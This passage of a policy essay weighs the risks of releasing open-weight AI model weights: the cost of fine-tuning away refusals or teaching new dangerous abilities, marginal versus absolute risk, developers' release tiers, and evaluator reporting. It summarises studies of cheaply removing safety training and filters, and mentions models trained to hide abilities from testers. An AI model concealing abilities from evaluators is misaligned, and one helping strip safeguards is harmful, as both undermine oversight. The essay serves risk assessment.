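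o3 is no longer a useful upper limit. SecureBio tested OpenAI's closed model GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and found that it exceeded every expert score on its question-and-answer tests. In 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that every model they had evaluated was well below the level that OpenAI calls High in cybersecurity. OpenAI has since rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High, as The Next Web reports.

Good test scores still don't show that a model can guide someone through practical work. Reflection AI gave 20 people without a scientific background five hours to write a laboratory plan with help from either Beam or Kimi K3. The expert grader gave 17 of the 20 plans a zero. The Kimi group had a higher average, almost entirely because of one participant. Even if that difference were real, refusals could explain it, since Kimi refused far fewer high-risk requests than Beam in the separate test. Testing a version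 of Beam without refusals would have given a better estimate of what an attacker could achieve.

The cybersecurity result may be the most out of date. Wallace and colleagues attributed the small gain to poor general performance on long tasks, and open-weight models have since improved considerably at those. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real software faults, gpt-oss scored 62.4% in OpenAI's tests, while GLM-5.2 scored 80.0% in Thinking Machines' comparison. The companies may have run the test differently, but the gap is large. If general weakness limited gpt-oss, the same security training could help a newer model more. It could also help less, if better general training has already brought out most of what the model can do.

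The Next Web reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber, OpenAI's closed specialist version, is better than Sol at a narrow offensive task but worse at finding vulnerabilities and writing them up. OpenAI attributes the worse performance to the model's shorter, less detailed reports. The models that learned new facts from brief answers had a similar problem, because they then replied too briefly to do other work. An evaluator who repeats the gpt-oss study on a newer open-weight model would need to check whether short answers are lowering its scores before concluding that domain training had added nothing.

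## Whether the distinction matters for judging released weights

A developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights needs to estimate how much harm people could do with them. Whether fine-tuning elicits a dangerous ability or teaches it matters to that estimate mainly because it affects the cost of the training, which limits how many people can do it. But if even one of them publishes the fine-tuned weights, everyone else can use them without doing the training.

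### The price of each kind of gain

Bringing out a latent ability is often cheap. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B for under $200 of computing. Teaching a new ability also requires data containing the missing knowledge, and someone who can prepare the data and tell whether the training worked.

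The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* divides attackers into four groups. Ordinary users run what others have published, and skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single powerful machine. Professional teams can retrain a whole model and build software around it. Well-resourced actors have data, money and computing power comparable to an AI developer's. Skilled developers can obtain an ability that costs $200, while an expensive one may be available only to well-resourced actors.

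But the computing needed to teach a model new capability can be cheap too. Maiwald and colleagues spent less than $80 restoring what a filter had kept out of a protein model. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that even if a model resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning, those steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The paper leaves open whether getting the training data is a serious obstacle.

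Training data can cost far more than computing. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black estimate in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, cost about $1 million to train at 2021 prices and could cost as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. The public database of protein structures it learned from cost about $12 billion and took decades to build. Cheaper computing does little to help an attacker who needs data that nobody has collected. If the data are already public, teaching a model a new capability may cost little more than eliciting a latent one.

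Coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software, also reduce the expertise an attacker needs. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, used one to repeat the experiment by Black and colleagues that partly undid the filtering of the genome model Evo 2. The work took a weekend and cost about $760, and the agent never refused.

The model improved only modestly. On viral sequences used in training, its median perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts them, fell from 3.61 to 2.44. On held-out sequences it fell from 3.60 to 3.09, a difference that could be due to chance. Lukosiute also had training code that another team had since published. Righetti and colleagues consider the risk from the modified model low because other public models already do better. Their experiment supports the claim that fine-tuning is becoming less laborious more strongly than the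 claim that a novice could teach a model something dangerous.

### When someone publishes the tuned weights

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people would misuse a certain ability if they had it. In one open-weight model the ability is latent. Bringing it out costs $200, and 2,000 of these people have the money and skill. Another model lacks the ability. Teaching it costs $500,000, and only four of them could do that. If anyone publishes the tuned weights, the others only have to pay to run the model, and 5,000 of them can afford to.

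| | Latent ability | Taught ability |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the fine-tuning | $200 | $500,000 |
| Likely users before anyone publishes tuned weights | 2,000 | 4 |
| Likely users afterwards | 5,000 | 5,000 |

Before publication, the latent ability has 500 times as many users. After publication, the numbers are equal, so a great deal depends on how likely publication is. Suppose everyone who can do the training does it, and each has an independent 10% chance of publishing within a year. Someone will almost certainly publish the model with the latent ability. For the taught ability, the chance is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, and the expected number of users is

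0.34 × 5,000 + 0.66 × 4 ≈ 1,700

If each person's chance of publishing is 1%, the expected number of users falls to about 200, while the latent ability still has about 5,000. The high cost of teaching therefore reduces the expected number of users by a factor of 25 in this case and 3 in the previous one. Both reductions are worthwhile, but much smaller than you would expect from the costs alone.

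Criminals who have spent $500,000 may prefer to keep the model to themselves or sell access to it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* reports that people have published thousands of text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards, but these mostly show that people share cheap modifications.

A company has more reason to publish an expensive modification if it has a legitimate use for it. The Chinese company Z.ai built its open-weight model GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2. According to the model card, *GLM-5.3*, every gain came from post-training, the stage after pretraining, and GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's results on tests of exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had the model practise security tasks in controlled environments.

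Z.ai owned GLM-5.2 and had a large developer's resources, so an outside attacker might not have managed the same improvement. The scores also don't show how much of the improvement was latent in GLM-5.2. But its published weights already contained whatever was latent, and once Z.ai published GLM-5.3, other people could use the improved version without repeating the training.

Counting users also treats them all as equally dangerous. If only a well-funded group could carry out the rest of an attack, the four who can afford $500,000 for the taught ability may matter more than thousands of ordinary users.

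### What a test can miss

A tester can easily overlook a latent ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, acknowledges that its tests probably underestimate open-weight models slightly because the testers made no special effort to bring out the models' best performance. The experiments with password-locked models show that the underestimate can be much larger when a model has learned to hide an ability.

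This kind of mistake is hard to correct after the weights are released. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update to OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o was excessively flattering and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It couldn't do the same for gpt-oss, which had over 3 million downloads a month when *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* made this comparison.

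Developers can fine-tune a model before release to assess the worst case. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats analyzing harm under malicious fine-tuning as a requirement for this assessment. The test measures the tuned model. A model that scores 70 on a dangerous task is equally useful to an attacker whether fine-tuning elicited the ability or taught it, so the distinction does not matter for a decision based only on that score.

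No evaluator can try every method and dataset, but the source of the gain suggests how much further the score might rise. If the model learned most of what it gained from a small set of documents, and the score was still rising when the data ran out, a larger set would probably raise it further. If the gain came mostly from latent capability, more documents might add little, but someone could find a better elicitation method after the release. Two models that both score 70 might therefore need different safety margins.

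### Keeping knowledge out of the weights

The distinction matters more directly for choosing safeguards. A safeguard that only hides knowledge leaves a latent ability that an attacker can recover, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading unlearning methods. It ranks filtering the pretraining data among the most durable defences, because an attacker can't reactivate knowledge the model never learned.

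But an attacker may not need the knowledge to be in the weights. In *Deep Ignorance*, models trained on filtered data could answer questions when the prompt supplied the missing facts. A model that can search the web and work through a long task might therefore be dangerous without having memorised much about the subject. If so, general skill would matter more than stored knowledge, and filtering one subject out of the training data would do little to reduce that skill.

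A recent result in cybersecurity supports this. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. This cost roughly $1,000 for each of six releases. The model could work from the published fixes, so it didn't need to have memorised the flaws.

Biology may be different, since some of the necessary facts may be unpublished or hard to recognise. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* suggests that models, like human experts, may be better at finding answers in fields they already know, and adds that nobody appears to have tested this directly in large models. A useful experiment would give a filtered and an unfiltered model the same search tools and a long practical task. If the filtered model did as well, the risk would depend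 much less on whether the knowledge was in the weights.

### When the attacker supplies the data

If the dangerous content comes from an attacker's own documents, it is tempting to conclude that the release adds little. The attacker could use the same documents to train a model that is already public. To measure what the new release adds, an evaluator would need to tune both models:

added ability = new model's score after tuning − best existing open model's score after the same tuning

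Wallace and colleagues' gpt-oss study didn't include this comparison.

One weakness of the argument is that models don't all learn equally well from the same documents. Han and colleagues estimated that a larger model would need much less synthetic text than a small one to learn a set of stories. A new release might be the first open model able to make use of a particular dataset. In that case the release would add a great deal, even though the attacker supplied every fact.

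Releasing a model with a latent ability also adds little if every leading open model has the same hidden knowledge and $200 of fine-tuning will bring it out of any of them. Knowing whether fine-tuning revealed an ability or taught it is therefore not enough to judge how much a release adds.

### Marginal and absolute risk

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes marginal risk as how much a release increases risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. Absolute risk is the total risk after the release. A new model that is only as capable as a free one already available has low marginal risk, even if both could help someone cause a disaster.

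Small increases in risk can therefore add up to an unacceptable total. Suppose a government considers any open model that scores above 50 on a certain test too dangerous. The best open model scores 30, and developers follow a rule that a new release may beat the best existing one by at most 5 points. They release models that score 35, 40, 45, 50 and 55. Every release follows the rule, but the fifth exceeds the government's limit.

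A fixed limit would have stopped the fifth release, and so would measuring every release against the original score of 30. But a fixed limit is less useful once somebody has ignored it. If a model that scores 55 is already on thousands of computers, refusing to publish another may protect almost nobody. Developers need the marginal comparison to see what a refusal would achieve, but they also need the absolute one to see how much danger has built up.

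The marginal comparison also depends on the baseline. A closed model's developer can monitor users, ban them and control how they fine-tune it. These controls are imperfect, but treating an open model as interchangeable with an equally capable closed one would understate what the open release adds.

The absolute limit may need to change too. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends considering society's defences, so an ability that is acceptable in a country that patches software quickly could be unacceptable elsewhere. It also recommends lower capability limits for open models than for closed ones, because the developer can't add controls later.

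### Current release policies

On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a policy that uses both kinds of comparison. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) and ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company will put each new model in one of three tiers for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

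| Tier | Ability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | Analysis of fixed "red lines", measures to reduce risk, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to leading closed models | Committee approval and a documented safety margin below the red lines |

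Because the tiers are relative, an unpublished model can move from L3 to L1 just because competitors release better ones. The absolute red lines should stop a series of L2 releases from adding up to an unacceptable risk. But according to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek will rely on expert judgment instead of numerical limits and hasn't promised to publish its full safety-margin analyses. Outsiders may therefore be unable to check whether a model was close to a red line.

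None of the tiers depends on whether an ability was latent or taught. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策*, reports that DeepSeek will turn off its server-side safety filters to test every model it proposes to publish. This makes sense because downloaded weights don't include those filters. But turning them off doesn't remove refusals trained into the weights or bring out other latent abilities. If testing stopped there, a model could get an L1 rating because its abilities stayed hidden during testing. Fine-tuning the model before testing it would make that error less likely.

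The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written by Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI, assigns releases to three zones. In the green zone, a developer can publish the weights with standard precautions if the risk from modified versions is also acceptable. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts the release or makes it gradual, and in the red zone, the developer suspends it. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 gradually, giving selected security partners access before it published the full weights.

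*Beyond the Binary* (2026) also proposes release tiers that depend on demonstrated safety. All these approaches can delay publication, which gives evaluators time to look for latent abilities.

The US government has been less specific. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in 2024 that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor the risks and respond to them as models improved. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that what the government should do about open-weight models still gets surprisingly little attention. Most capable open-weight models are Chinese, so restricting only American developers would leave many of them available.

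### How far open models trail

The gap between open and closed models helps determine marginal risk. Researchers usually estimate the gap by finding an earlier closed model that performs about as well as a new open one. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and AISI both did this for GLM-5.2 in July 2026. Epoch AI compares models on an index that combines many tests, while *How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis, used 17 separate benchmarks.

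| Estimate | What it measures | How far open models trail |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 | about 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall ability, GLM-5.2 | about 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall ability | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
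| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The longer lag on private benchmarks may mean that public ones overstate open models' abilities, perhaps because developers can train on similar questions. The gap also depends on the task. Axios reports that GLM-5.3 beat two leading American models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on a test of finding known software flaws. But The Decoder reports that another Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive security tasks when the British and American institutes tested it.

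AISI describes the gap as time for defenders to prepare using the best closed models before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. On its cybersecurity tests, the gap was 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and later narrowed.

The cost of teaching a model a new ability matters less if open models will soon have that ability anyway. Suppose an attacker needs six months and $500,000 to teach today's open model an ability that next year's open models will have. Publishing today's weights then brings the ability forward by a few months for the few people who can pay. A few months' delay could still be valuable to someone defending a hospital's network. And "someone will release it soon" is a poor excuse if every developer relies on it, because their own releases make the ability available.

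### What an evaluator should report

Whether fine-tuning elicited a dangerous ability or taught it, the evaluator should report the model's score on tests of that ability, the effort needed to reach it, and the source of the gain. A single worst-case score doesn't show who could achieve it, so it is better to report results at several levels of effort. It is also better to apply the same training to the best existing open model for comparison.

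| Training | New model | Best existing open model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 35 | none |
| Refusal removal | 41 | 38 | $200 |
| Refusal removal and training on public documents | 52 | 44 | $6,000 |
| Refusal removal and training on specially collected data | 68 | 63 | $500,000 |

As released, the new model looks safer than the existing one because it refuses more questions. With $200 of training it is 3 points more capable, and with $6,000 it is 8 points more capable. If the limit for acceptable risk is 60 points, a well-funded attacker can already exceed it with the existing model. The new release adds the most capability for people who can spend a few thousand dollars, and readers would miss this if a report gave only the highest score.

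The evaluator should list the costs of computing, data and skilled labour separately, with a date, because they can change at different rates. A coding agent may halve the labour without making a private dataset any easier to get. The evaluator should also say whether the data are public and whether the score was still rising when training stopped.

To identify the source of the gain, the evaluator should start from the version without refusals, report results with and without web access, and test the model on held-out facts from the same field. If the training was supervised, excess description length can add evidence. For skills, the evaluator can report how often the model succeeded in repeated attempts before training. Some of the gain will often remain unexplained, and the report should label that share as unknown.

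In the invented report, the developer's next step would depend partly on whether the 11 points gained from public documents came from latent knowledge or new learning. If the knowledge was mostly latent, filtering it out of the next model's pretraining data would force attackers to supply it themselves. If the documents taught it, more filtering would achieve little, because the pretraining data may already lack it and anyone can still download the documents. Restricting access to the dataset might still work for the model that learned from specially collected data.
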